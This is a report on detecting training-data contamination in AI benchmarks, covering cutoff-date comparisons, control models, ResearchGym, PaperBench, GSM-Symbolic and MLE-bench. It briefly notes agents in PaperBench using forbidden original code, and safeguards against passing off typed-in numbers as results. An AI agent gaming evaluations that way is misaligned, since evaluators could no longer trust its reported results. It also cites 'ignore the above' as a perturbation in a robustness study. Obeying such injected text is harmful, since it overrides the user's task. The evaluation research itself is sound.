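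In the first results, DeepSeek-Base-33B, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored about 60 percent on LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0 percent on those from September 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was November 2023, scored lower on LeetCode problems from that month onward. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, fell from 36.5 percent on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3 percent on later ones. These models are long out of date, but the method is still in use.

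### How quickly the problems expire

A benchmark that relies on new problems needs a steady supply of them, because later models may have been trained on the older ones. Jain and colleagues planned to keep adding problems to LiveCodeBench, and the collection did grow. But in March 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still reported new models' scores on version 6, using problems from August 2024 to May 2025.

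The problems are too old for some of the models in the comparison. One of these models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, came out in February 2026 and scored 74.6 percent. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives its cutoff as 2026, without a month, so every problem in the set was public before the model's training data ended. The score may still reflect real skill, but the problems' dates are no longer evidence of that. The same applies to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, whose cutoffs the same paper gives as August and December 2025.

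Yang and colleagues' own model scored 87.2 percent on the same problems. Its training included about 165,000 coding prompts that originally came from contest sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder. This is a reasonable way to train a programmer, since human competitors also practice on old contests, but it means an evaluator has to know which contests the training collection covers as well as when the model's general training data end.

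A related benchmark, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), captures problems even earlier, while each contest is still running and before accepted solutions or discussions appear online. It uses Codeforces and two major series of olympiads and university contests, and leaves out LeetCode because its problems are easier and especially prone to contamination. The first set had 584 problems from before late April 2025. Without tools, the best model at the time solved 53 percent of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

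Capturing problems early fixes their dates precisely, but the solutions go online after the contest, and later models can train on them. Yang and colleagues also report LiveCodeBench Pro scores for problems from the second quarter of 2025. To interpret a score on a "live" benchmark, a reader needs to know the problems' dates and the model's training cutoff, not just the benchmark's name. If the problems came first, the reader should treat the score like one on an ordinary public test.

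### What a drop after the cutoff can show

A model may do worse on problems from after its training cutoff because the earlier problems were contaminated or because the later contests were harder. Monthly scores may also vary because they are based on few problems. LiveCodeBench, for example, has about 18 LeetCode problems per month.

Jain and colleagues' data make chance and harder problems unlikely explanations for DeepSeek's drop. A fall from 60 percent to about zero is too large to be luck, even with 18 problems. If LeetCode had suddenly become that much harder, other models should have dropped too, but GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3, Gemini Pro and Mistral Large showed no drastic change over the same months. All models' scores on AtCoder problems were also fairly stable, except possibly in May and June. This pattern is consistent with DeepSeek having been trained on LeetCode problems. DeepSeek's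 developers had noticed unusually high scores on the July and August contests and acknowledged possible contamination. Codestral's eight-point drop is much weaker evidence of contamination, since a slightly harder batch of problems could have caused it.

Zhang and Stadie examine the inference more formally. Their study mostly concerns forecasting, where a model gives the probability of an event and evaluators use past events to test it. They scored five leading models, each only on questions that were settled at least 30 days after its cutoff, so that it could not have memorized the answers. When they split each model's questions into an older and a newer half, four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, a pattern that evaluators usually take as evidence of a leak.

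Their explanation is recency, meaning that what a model learned in training applies better to the world near its cutoff than to the world a year later. Recency should matter little for a puzzle about sorting numbers, but it could matter a good deal in ML research. A model trained on this year's software libraries and training methods has a legitimate advantage on this year's tasks, which shrinks as the field changes.

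The difficulty can be put in one equation. Let *m* be a model's average error on questions from before its cutoff. Then

*m* = *m*₀ − *L*,

where *m*₀ is the error the model would have made without any leaked answers, and *L* is the amount by which leaks reduced it. An evaluator can measure only *m*. If it is 0.2, the honest error might be 0.2 with no leak, or 0.5 with a leak worth 0.3. Testing the model on more questions gives a more precise value of *m* but says nothing about how to divide it. Zhang and Stadie prove that this holds however many questions there are, so the evaluator needs information from outside the test.

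A control model can supply it. The evaluator picks a second model whose knowledge does not change at the date in question and calculates

*J* = (target − control)before − (target − control)after,

where "target" and "control" are the two models' scores. Suppose the target falls from 60 to 45 percent at its cutoff while the control falls from 80 to 70. The target was 20 points behind before the cutoff and is 25 points behind after it, so *J* is 5 points. The other 10 points of the target's drop also appear in the control, so harder problems probably caused them.

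Zhang and Stadie applied this calculation to 1,055 dated LiveCodeBench problems, using models with cutoffs in 2025 as controls. The controls may have trained on most of the problems, but the calculation only requires that their performance not shift at the date being tested, and it shouldn't if they trained on problems from both sides of that date. They found a jump of 9.0 points for a version of GPT-4o at its October 2023 cutoff and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any of the other dates tested. Harder contests are a poor explanation for this, because the increases in difficulty would have to coincide with the separate training schedules of two companies.

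The size of such a jump is less reliable than its existence. Subtracting the control model's score assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same amount, which may not be true if the control is much stronger or weaker. In one forecasting test, a well-matched control showed no significant leak, but using the old GPT-3.5 Turbo instead raised the estimate to 0.055 on the study's error scale. Zhang and Stadie also trained two nearly identical models on the same documents, except that only one model's training data included the answers to some questions. The jump at the cutoff was 0.052, about twice the true average effect of 0.024 on those questions. Part of the difference arose because the planted answers were mostly "no", which made the model lean toward "no" on later questions.

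With these corrections, Zhang and Stadie found a significant jump in forecasting for GPT-5.5 at its own cutoff. They found none for five other models that had looked suspicious in a plain before-and-after comparison. However, their tests could not reliably detect leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model.

### When there is no drop

The absence of a drop is even harder to interpret. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had the language model o4-mini write 1,643 questions based on theorems in mathematics and physics preprints. The preprints covered 26 months, and all eight models tested had training cutoffs within that period. If the models had memorized the older papers, they should have done worse on questions from newer ones, but on average they did 2.2 percentage points better.

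The result changed when the researchers blanked out important terms in the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill them in. On abstracts from an earlier collection of mathematics papers, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on papers published after their training cutoffs. On a sample of the researchers' own papers, the drops were only 0.7 to 2.3 points. The papers had probably been in the training data all along, but this helped the models mainly when the question repeated the original wording.

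Zhang and colleagues then repeated this with LiveCodeBench, using o4-mini to rewrite 400 of its problems so that the original solutions would still work. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which had both scored clearly lower on original problems published after their training cutoffs. On the rewritten problems, neither model showed a clear drop.

A further experiment used OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public. The researchers chose 40 papers known to be in those data and estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5 percent of the time for the fill-in questions, but only 17.5 percent of the time for the rewritten ones. This is a large gap of 60 percentage points, though the sample is small.

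This could mean that rewriting merely hides a leak from the test, or that it stops the model from recalling the answer. In the second case, the flat line correctly shows that the score isn't inflated, even though the model has seen the source. This explanation seems more likely for LiveCodeBench, and Zhang and Stadie also favor it. This report counts exposure as contamination only if it raises the score.

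The results on the preprint questions are more ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues can't fully explain why models did better on the newer questions, and suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results. If so, the newer questions could have been easier, which could have hidden a small effect of contamination. They also say that the lack of a drop in scores doesn't prove there was no contamination.

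An evaluator can therefore put considerable trust in a sudden drop at a model's own cutoff that is absent from suitable controls. A gradual decline with no control is weak evidence. A flat line mainly helps rule out a large leak of those specific questions in that wording, and only if the later questions weren't easier.

### Building research tasks from recent papers

ResearchGym applies the same idea to ML research. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers that were too new for GPT-5 to have trained on and withheld the papers' methods.

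The researchers started with 1,387 papers that four major conferences had singled out in 2025. They had GPT-5 read each one and fill in a form about its code, measurements and computing needs, and they checked 100 of the forms by hand. They dropped surveys, theoretical papers, papers without public code or data, and anything that needed a GPU with more than 24 gigabytes of memory.

The researchers then cut the remaining 90 to five by hand. They rejected some papers because the datasets were larger than 300 gigabytes or required permission to download. Another measured speed on one device, so its baselines would have been meaningless on other hardware. In other papers, the new method was only a point or two better than the old ones. The researchers were not entirely consistent about this last criterion, since the published method in their continual-learning task beats the baseline by only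 1.3 points.

Removing a method from a paper's code is hard because the method is rarely in a single file and leaves traces in settings, shared functions and option names. Two of the researchers compared their edits for each task and settled the unclear cases together. They also put the original method back and ran it to check that the task could still reproduce the published result. They tried using language-model agents for this cleaning, but the agents did it poorly.

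The starting code still contained some hints. On the continual-learning task, agents kept proposing small add-on weights, a technique called LoRA, and the withheld method is also a version of LoRA. Garikaparthi and colleagues kept a file containing LoRA code because a baseline needed it, and noted that it might steer agents toward similar ideas. The agents might have chosen LoRA anyway because it is very popular, but starting code can reveal part of an answer no matter how recent the paper is.

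GPT-5 beat a baseline in only one of 15 runs, on a task about explaining which parts of a time series led a model to its prediction. The agent scored 0.589, against 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the published method. On a second version of the same measure, however, its best score was 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573. The agent also completed only 26.5 percent of the smaller tasks that make up the five main ones, and giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 didn't improve the results. Because GPT-5 is a 2025 model, these results are weak evidence of what the best agents can do now.

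This method yields far fewer problems than scraping contests. LiveCodeBench collected 511 problems from about a year of contests, almost entirely by machine. ResearchGym got one task from every 277 papers, and each task took substantial manual work. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose depth over breadth, so a less selective team could have kept more of the 90, but the benchmark would still have been small.

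This matters because a before-and-after comparison requires many tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50 percent of tasks from before its cutoff and would succeed on 30 percent of equally difficult new ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual significance threshold, an evaluator needs roughly 90 tasks on each side of the cutoff, or 180 in total. Contests supply that many problems in less than five months. At ResearchGym's yield, that many tasks would require about 50,000 conference papers of the same standing. So in practice, dates can help an evaluator avoid leaks in ML research tasks but are little help in detecting them.

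### Paper dates and model cutoffs

A contest problem becomes public on the day of the contest, but an ML paper usually appears as a preprint months before its conference, sometimes with its code. Two of ResearchGym's papers were presented at a conference in April 2025 but had been online since October 2024. An evaluator who relied on the conference date would have considered them safe to test on any model trained up to early 2025.

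Garikaparthi and colleagues checked the preprints. GPT-5's cutoff, September 30, 2024, came before all five papers, but only about three weeks before two of them. The table compares the preprint dates with that cutoff and with two later ones that Zhang and Stadie list.

| Task | First preprint | GPT-5 (September 2024) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2025) | GPT-5.4 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images and text | October 21, 2024 | New | Exposed | Exposed |
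| Replaying experience in reinforcement learning | October 23, 2024 | New | Exposed | Exposed |
| Continual learning | January 22, 2025 | New | Exposed | Exposed |
| Explaining time-series predictions | June 5, 2025 | New | New | Exposed |
| Splitting materials-science text | June 9, 2025 | New | New | Exposed |

"Exposed" means only that the paper was public before the cutoff, so the model could have trained on it. Within a year of GPT-5's cutoff, publication dates no longer ruled out contamination for any of the five tasks. GPT-5.4's score on ResearchGym would be hard to compare with GPT-5's, because the newer model may be better at research or may remember the papers.

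Preprint dates can also be too late. ICLR, the conference behind the continual-learning paper, posts submissions publicly during review, so that paper was probably available some months before its January preprint. Authors may also present an early version at a workshop or put the code online first. The evaluator therefore has to search, paper by paper, for the earliest date on which somebody could have read about the method.

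Cutoffs are also imprecise. Developers often give only the month, and for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B Zhang and Stadie had only the year. Their rule of leaving at least 30 days between a model's cutoff and the first question seems a sensible minimum for research tasks too. That rule would have excluded two of the five ResearchGym tasks for GPT-5.

The best remedy is to build tasks faster. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than ten months after its cutoff, so in principle every paper from those months could have been used to test it on the day it was released. But ResearchGym did not appear until 2026, when models with later cutoffs were already on their way. A contest scraper can turn a new problem into a test within days. To do something similar, an ML evaluator would have to continuously find suitable preprints and turn them into tasks before the next generation of models arrives. Garikaparthi and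 colleagues hope that better models will eventually strip methods out of code reliably, which would remove the slowest step.

### New papers made of old methods

A problem published after a model was trained can still depend largely on techniques the model saw in training. Zheng and colleagues had olympiad medalists label the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by the kind of thinking they require. The models of 2025 did well on problems that mostly call for known techniques, such as standard data structures, but much worse on problems that depend on spotting something unusual, as many puzzles about games do. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the standard techniques appear word for word in training data.

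New ML papers, like unpublished ones, mostly combine published techniques. In the reinforcement-learning task, the withheld method trains a generative model to produce experiences for an agent to learn from, favoring those from which the agent can learn most. An AI system attempting the task could know about generative models and ways to rank experiences without having seen the paper. The successful run on the time-series task also used existing techniques, including one that averages explanations over noisy copies of the input, but Garikaparthi and colleagues describe the resulting method as novel and different from the withheld one.

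A publication date after the model was trained protects only the choice of combination, and how much that matters varies from paper to paper. An evaluator can roughly estimate this by first asking an older model to suggest approaches, much as First Proof screened its candidate problems. If the model proposes the withheld method straight away, the task mostly measures execution, even if nothing has leaked.

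One advantage of ML research over contests here is that an agent's code and notes show which method it tried, so the evaluator can compare methods as well as scores. The withheld continual-learning method adjusts the size and the direction of LoRA updates separately, whereas the agents relied on penalties. If a model with a later cutoff proposed the withheld method in its first hour, even in a single run, the evaluator would have reason to suspect recall, but not proof, because the model might have worked the idea out or learned it from a later paper on something else. With only five tasks, though, an evaluator would probably learn more from this comparison than from any statistical test on the scores.

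### Giving the agent the paper

Another way to deal with exposure is to give every agent the method. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a paper and asks it to reproduce the results by writing all of the code from scratch. The benchmark covers 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading ML conference. Having read one of them during training is no great advantage, because every agent can read it during the test.

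Grading takes the most work, because reproducing a paper involves many separate steps. Starace and colleagues worked with an author of each paper to break the task into a list of specific requirements, 8,316 across all the papers. Each list took several weeks to prepare. When the agent has finished, the graders run its code on a fresh machine, which makes it harder to pass off typed-in numbers as results. A language model then marks each requirement as met or not met, and the final score is a weighted average of these marks.

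In April 2025, the best agent tested on PaperBench scored 21.0 percent. On three of the benchmark's papers, people who had or were working toward ML doctorates scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 percent. Like the ResearchGym results, these scores are now old. They also measure a narrower ability, since an agent can do well on PaperBench without coming up with a research idea.

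In PaperBench, the original code for each paper is the answer that could leak. Agents may browse the web but may not use the original repositories or other people's reproductions. Starace and colleagues searched the logs of 646 runs for forbidden addresses, found 10 violations, and gave those runs a score of zero. But searching the logs cannot show whether a model saw the code during training, and a model whose training data extend well past the summer of 2024 may already have seen much of it. To measure reproduction from scratch, evaluators therefore still need recent papers, and they have to check when both the papers and their code became public.

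## Changing the details of known problems

An evaluator can alter old problems instead of waiting for new ones. If a model has memorized that the answer to a well-known word problem is 72, changing the numbers makes that answer wrong. Researchers call the altered version a perturbation when they intend it to be as hard as the original but no longer match a memorized answer. A program can generate thousands of perturbations, so they cost far less than new problems written by experts. The best-known benchmark of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple built in 2024 from the school word problems in GSM8K.

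### How GSM-Symbolic turns a problem into a template

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built *GSM-Symbolic* from 100 problems in GSM8K's test set. In each one they replaced the names and numbers with variables, listed the values each variable could take, added conditions to keep the problem sensible, and wrote the solution as a formula. Here is a small invented template of the same kind, with two instances.

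| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Text | NAME packs N jars of jam into boxes of K jars and sells each box for P dollars. How much money does NAME receive? |
| Values | NAME: Ana, Tomas or Mei. N: 24 to 96. K: 4, 6 or 8. P: 5 to 20. |
| Condition | K divides N exactly |
| Answer | (N ÷ K) × P |
| Instance A | Ana packs 48 jars of jam into boxes of 6 jars and sells each box for 9 dollars. Answer: 8 × 9 = 72 dollars |
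| Instance B | Tomas packs 84 jars of jam into boxes of 4 jars and sells each box for 15 dollars. Answer: 21 × 15 = 315 dollars |

The condition rules out half-empty boxes. The formula gives the correct answer to every instance with no extra work. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a program to check that each problem's original numbers met the template's conditions and produced the original answer. They also read ten random instances of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

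They generated 50 instances of each template and arranged them in 50 sets of 100 questions, so every set had one version of each original problem. They tested 25 models on all the sets. Four were OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the rest were open models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### What the 2024 scores showed

Testing a model on fifty sets gives a distribution of scores instead of the single score from an ordinary benchmark, so the evaluator can see where the model's score on the original problems falls within it. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score fell on the high side. Google's Gemma2-9B, for example, scored 87 percent on the originals and averaged 79.1 percent on the variants. Its scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, even though every set required the same reasoning. GPT-4o barely changed, with 95 percent on the originals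 and 94.9 percent on the variants.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also went further and hypothesized that language models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. In support, they found that changing only the names in a problem affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. Adding two more steps to each problem cut the average accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B from 79.1 to 41.8 percent, although o1-preview stayed above 90 percent.

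### Memory, brittle reasoning or chance

A model could do better on the originals for three reasons. It may have memorized them. Its reasoning may be brittle, so it solves a problem with some numbers and fails with others, whether or not it has seen any version before. Or it may have been lucky, since the score on the originals comes from only 100 questions.

Luck is the easiest of these to check. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of such questions right in the long run. If the questions are independent, its score on 100 of them has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, so a six-point gap would not be surprising. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024) reanalyzes the published scores, also assuming independence. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Together, the models gave only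 weak evidence of a decline.

Two of those four results may come from a copying error. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7b have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the variants, and so do the two versions of Llama3-8b. Different models are unlikely to match this closely by chance. The results in doubt are for the base Gemma-7b, one of the three models that seemed to do worse, and the base Llama3-8b, the one that seemed to do better.

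Mirzadeh and colleagues had used another test and found significant differences for most of the models they plotted. They treated the score on the originals as exact and checked whether the average of the 50 sets differed from it. For Gemma2-9B, that average has a standard error of 3.0/√50, or about 0.4 points, so a gap of less than one point would count as significant. In a later version of the paper, they accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but argue that anyone who understands a school problem should solve every version of it, so there should be hardly any variation to explain. That standard is reasonable for judging brittleness, but it doesn't help show that a model has memorized the originals.

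The spread of scores across the 50 sets is a better yardstick. If the original problems were another draw from the templates, a model's score on them should fall within that spread. A calculation from the published table puts the original score 3.3 standard deviations above the 50-set average for Microsoft's Phi-2, 2.6 for Gemma2-9B, 1.7 for Phi-3.5-mini and less than 0.1 for GPT-4o. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the largest gaps, but it could plausibly explain many of the smaller ones.

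Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. They found a significant drop in eight, before any correction for running 20 tests, of which one would be expected to come out significant by chance.

They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. In the jam template, 21 × 15 is harder to compute than 8 × 9, although the reasoning is identical. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for number size, four of the eight drops were no longer significant. ICLR Blogposts had pointed to the same problem in the example template printed in the original paper. The original problem involved 62 toys, but the template drew totals between 100 and 500, so it could not produce the original problem. For that template, the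 larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by an estimated 4.5 points, compared with its overall drop of 5.9.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that models such as Gemma2-9B do arithmetic almost perfectly in this range. Both sides may be right about different models. Długosz and colleagues changed the worked examples that each model received before a question, to see what would eliminate the drop. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model could write Python code instead of calculating, so it probably struggled with arithmetic. The drop for Gemma-2b, a smaller model, disappeared when the examples listed the known quantities under a heading, which suggests that it had trouble tracking what each number referred to. They found no explanation for the drops in Gemma2-9B and Mathstral except patterns learned in training.

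These diagnoses are tentative. A drop that is no longer significant may still exist, and the models may simply be sensitive to the format of the examples, as Długosz and colleagues acknowledge. The table lists more direct ways to test each explanation.

| Explanation | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Memorized items | Write new problems, turn them into templates by the same rules, and compare each new problem with its variants. If only the famous problems have an advantage over their variants, memory is the likely cause. |
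| Brittle reasoning | Give the model the same variant many times, then different variants of the same template. A brittle model keeps failing on particular variants, including ones that nobody has published. |
| Sampling error | Add more original problems. A gap due to chance shrinks toward zero. |

Comparing famous problems with new ones is the most useful of these for detecting contamination. It also controls for any difficulty added by larger numbers if the evaluator chooses the number ranges the same way for both groups, because that difficulty then affects both.

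Random variants can also miss a model's worst failures. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell et al., 2026) searched each template for the names and numbers that a given model found hardest. In tests on models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, this produced drops in performance up to five times larger than random sampling did. The search is a good way to find brittle reasoning, but it can't show memorization. Because it picks hard variants, a model would do worse on them than on the original even if it had never seen either.

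### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

The most widely quoted result from *GSM-Symbolic* comes from a separate experiment, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. The paper reports accuracy drops of up to 65 percent. Phi-3-mini went from 85 percent on the originals to 18 percent, GPT-4o from 95 to 63.1, and o1-preview from 96 to 77.4. Some models barely recovered even when the prompt included eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem.

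These drops are much too large to be chance, and ICLR Blogposts found them significant for every model. But they are not evidence of contamination, since a model that had never seen GSM8K could make the same mistake. The extra clause also changes the task, because the solver now has to decide which facts matter.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a forum post about a rerun in March 2026, argues that many such clauses are ambiguous. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones for the rerun, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each added clause was truly irrelevant. Only 117 passed. One rejected clause said that a review had changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which could well change his total. On all 945 questions, scores fell about as much as in 2024. On the 117 that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and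 Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, and no loss was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Progress in AI can't explain this difference, because GPT-4o was also one of the models in the 2024 paper. The wording of the clauses evidently matters a great deal. However, a filter that relies on a language model may keep only the clauses that language models can easily ignore. A second auditing model kept 36 percent of the clauses, while the first kept 12 percent. The clause about small kiwis is fairly clear, yet two models in 2024 still got the problem wrong. The rerun shows that ambiguity can cause a large drop, but not how much of the original drop it caused.

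*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) used the same 100 problems. A language model rewrote them in seven ways, such as paraphrasing, adding spelling mistakes or inserting irrelevant sentences, at up to five levels of severity. Of the 5,673 rewritten questions, 4,473 passed automatic checks. The table gives some of the results as percentages. Except in the results for the unchanged problems, heavily altered questions count more than lightly altered ones.

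| Model | Unchanged problems | Paraphrased | Irrelevant sentences added | Conflicting instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 72.9 | 56.1 |

Irrelevant sentences hurt only GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the four models, whereas instructions such as "ignore the above" hurt all of them. The models did worst on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to point out the problem. Three of the four pointed it out only 7 or 8 percent of the time, and otherwise mostly calculated an answer anyway.

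Golsefid's study measures robustness but provides little evidence about memorization. Except for the unanswerable questions, every rewritten problem keeps its original numbers and answer, so a model that had memorized the answer could still give it. Rewording does help detect memorization when a model's recall depends on the exact text, as with the LiveCodeBench problems that Zhang and colleagues rewrote. The four models are also well behind the best of late 2026, but o4-mini already solves 98 percent of the unchanged problems, so school arithmetic can no longer reveal much about the reasoning of stronger models.

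### Changing a machine learning task

The same idea is much harder to apply to research. Take the image classifier from earlier, where an agent has 24 hours on one GPU to improve a program with 70 percent accuracy. The template for this task is "improve PROGRAM's score on DATASET, measured by METRIC, within BUDGET". An evaluator might fill it in like this (all the numbers are invented).

| Variable | Original task | Changed task |
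|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A famous public set of photographs with equal numbers in each class | Unpublished photographs of museum insects, with some species much rarer than others |
| Metric | Accuracy over all images | Accuracy for each species, averaged so that rare species count equally |
| Compute limit | 24 hours on one GPU | 4 hours on the same GPU |
| Starting program's score | 70% | Unknown until someone runs it |
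| Reference solution's score | 82% | Unknown until someone adapts, tunes and runs it |

The jam template includes a formula for the answer, but no formula can calculate the score that a good researcher would reach with a given dataset, metric and compute limit. The evaluator has to train models to find out. Suppose the task has three baselines and one reference solution, and each needs three runs because training is noisy. If each run takes four GPU-hours, the total is 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 GPU-hours.

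The evaluator also has to tune all four methods for the new data. A reference solution with its old settings would do badly on the insects, and an agent that only tuned the learning rate might appear to beat a published method. Twenty tuning runs for each method add another 320 GPU-hours. Fifty versions of this task, as many as GSM-Symbolic has for each problem, would take about 18,400 GPU-hours before any agent started work.

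The new dataset may also be harder or leave less room for improvement. Suppose the starting program scores 55 percent on the insects and the tuned reference solution 61 percent, while the agent scores 80 percent on the original task and 58 percent on the new one. The agent's 22-point drop looks like strong evidence of memorization, but the starting program fell by 15 points without remembering anything. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between the starting program and the reference solution that the agent closed:

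original: (80 − 70) / (82 − 70) = 0.83

changed: (58 − 55) / (61 − 55) = 0.50.

The agent still does worse on the changed task. But if its score varies by two points from run to run, as it did for the best agents Kampa and colleagues tested on images, the 0.50 could easily have been 0.2 or 0.8. Even a real difference might only mean that scores on the insect task are harder to improve.

A control would help here, as it does when evaluators compare scores before and after a training cutoff. One candidate is a simple program that automatically tries standard networks and settings within the same time limit and has no memory of the famous dataset. If its share of the gap falls about as much as the agent's, the new dataset is probably just harder. The control isn't perfect, because a shorter time limit may hurt a blind search more than it hurts an agent that can plan. It therefore makes sense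 to change only the dataset at first, and to change the metric and the time limit in separate versions.

### Why a remembered method survives

Changing the dataset makes remembered labels and scores useless, and remembered settings less useful. But an agent that remembers a good network design and weight averaging from published papers, as in the earlier example, can still apply both to the insect dataset.

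GSM-Symbolic has the same limitation, although it matters less there. Every instance of the jam template can be solved by dividing the number of jars by the box size and multiplying by the price. A model that has learned this procedure will solve them all, which is fine because school problems are meant to test the use of known procedures. In research, finding the procedure is often the main task. Changing the dataset can therefore show whether an agent's engineering knowledge carries over to a new task, but reveals almost nothing about whether the agent can invent a method.

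An evaluator could make a bigger change so that the remembered method no longer works, such as a time limit too short for the known network to finish training or a metric that penalizes its typical mistakes. But then nobody knows which method is best, and the evaluator has to do new research to produce a reference solution. If the change is small enough that the old reference solution is still good, an agent that remembers it can use it too. Word problems avoid this dilemma because the same formula gives the answer to every version.

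It takes less work to disguise the task without changing its substance. The evaluator can remove the dataset's name, rename files and columns, and renumber the classes. None of this should affect the baselines' scores, so the evaluator doesn't have to rerun them. These changes make the task harder to recognize, but an agent can still use prior knowledge about that kind of problem. Renaming columns may also remove information that a human researcher would use, such as which measurement is a patient's blood pressure, so the evaluator has to do it carefully.

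### MLE-bench's rewritten competitions

OpenAI tried disguising known problems in a limited way in *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. An agent has 24 hours for each competition and earns a medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the human entries. The competitions are public, and winners often explain their methods in online discussions, so a model may have read about the best solutions during training.

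To test for this, the researchers rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand. They removed every mention of Kaggle and the competition's name, and cut any unnecessary text. GPT-4o attempted the competitions using AIDE, a program that repeatedly prompts a model to improve its solution. It won medals in 8.5 percent of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4 percent with the rewritten ones, with standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points.

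The standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 1.0²), or about 1.2 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2.4 points to a gain of about 2.2. It is therefore very unlikely that GPT-4o owed most of its medals to recognizing the descriptions, but recognition could still account for up to about a quarter of them.

It also can't rule out other kinds of contamination. Chan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions but not the data, so an agent might still have recognized a competition from its columns or images. In early experiments, the base version of GPT-4 could continue Kaggle's famous dataset of *Titanic* passengers from its first few rows. An agent can also benefit from having read the winner's account without recognizing the competition. If it has learned that a technique works well on medical scans, it will try that technique on any medical scans.

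The researchers also looked for this broader effect by measuring how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. They calculated the average probability it gave to each successive piece of text on the competition's main page and in its five most popular discussion posts, because models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Familiarity was not correlated with GPT-4o's performance. This is mildly reassuring, but the most discussed competitions may also be the hardest to win, which could hide a benefit from having read about them.

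Chan and colleagues also required the agent to train a separate model to make its predictions, so that it could not simply fill in remembered labels. Kaggle often keeps its test labels hidden, so for many competitions the researchers had to build new test sets from public training data, whose labels the agent's underlying model could have seen. They also compared the code of each medal-winning submission with the 50 leading public solutions and found no plagiarism. But they say that the reuse of high-level strategies is difficult to detect, and that their findings guarantee nothing about future models.

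GPT-4o was also too weak an agent to make much use of a remembered strategy. With AIDE, it produced a valid submission in only 55 percent of attempts. A stronger agent could gain more from the same exposure, so the 2024 result is weak evidence about a current model, even one trained on the same web pages.

Anyone who relies on a current model's MLE-bench score should repeat the test with that model. Ten runs of all 75 competitions would take up to 18,000 GPU-hours, so a smaller test may be more realistic. The evaluator could choose a few competitions with new data from the same source, such as later scans from the same hospital, and run the agent on four versions of each, pairing the original or rewritten description with the old or new data. A drop only with the rewritten description would suggest that the agent had recognized the competition by its text. A drop only with the new data would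 suggest that it had remembered something about the old data, unless the rerun baselines also fell. Even if the agent does equally well on all four versions, it may still be using the winner's method.

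## Keeping the test set private and limiting score feedback

An evaluator can avoid repeatedly rewriting problems by keeping them private, running the models on them, and releasing only the scores. The same test then works for years, and scores from different years are comparable. ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, is a useful case because its organizers published the flaws they found in their own test sets and redesigned them twice.

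The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the benchmark in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. One unstated rule, such as every shape falling to the bottom, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid within two attempts. Every puzzle follows a different rule, and none requires language or specialist knowledge.

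### Who can see the puzzles

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Prize 2024*, describe four sets of puzzles in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, with three levels of access.

| Set | Puzzles | Who has access | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training and public evaluation | 400 each | Everyone | Nothing. The sets teach the format and let researchers test their systems at home. |
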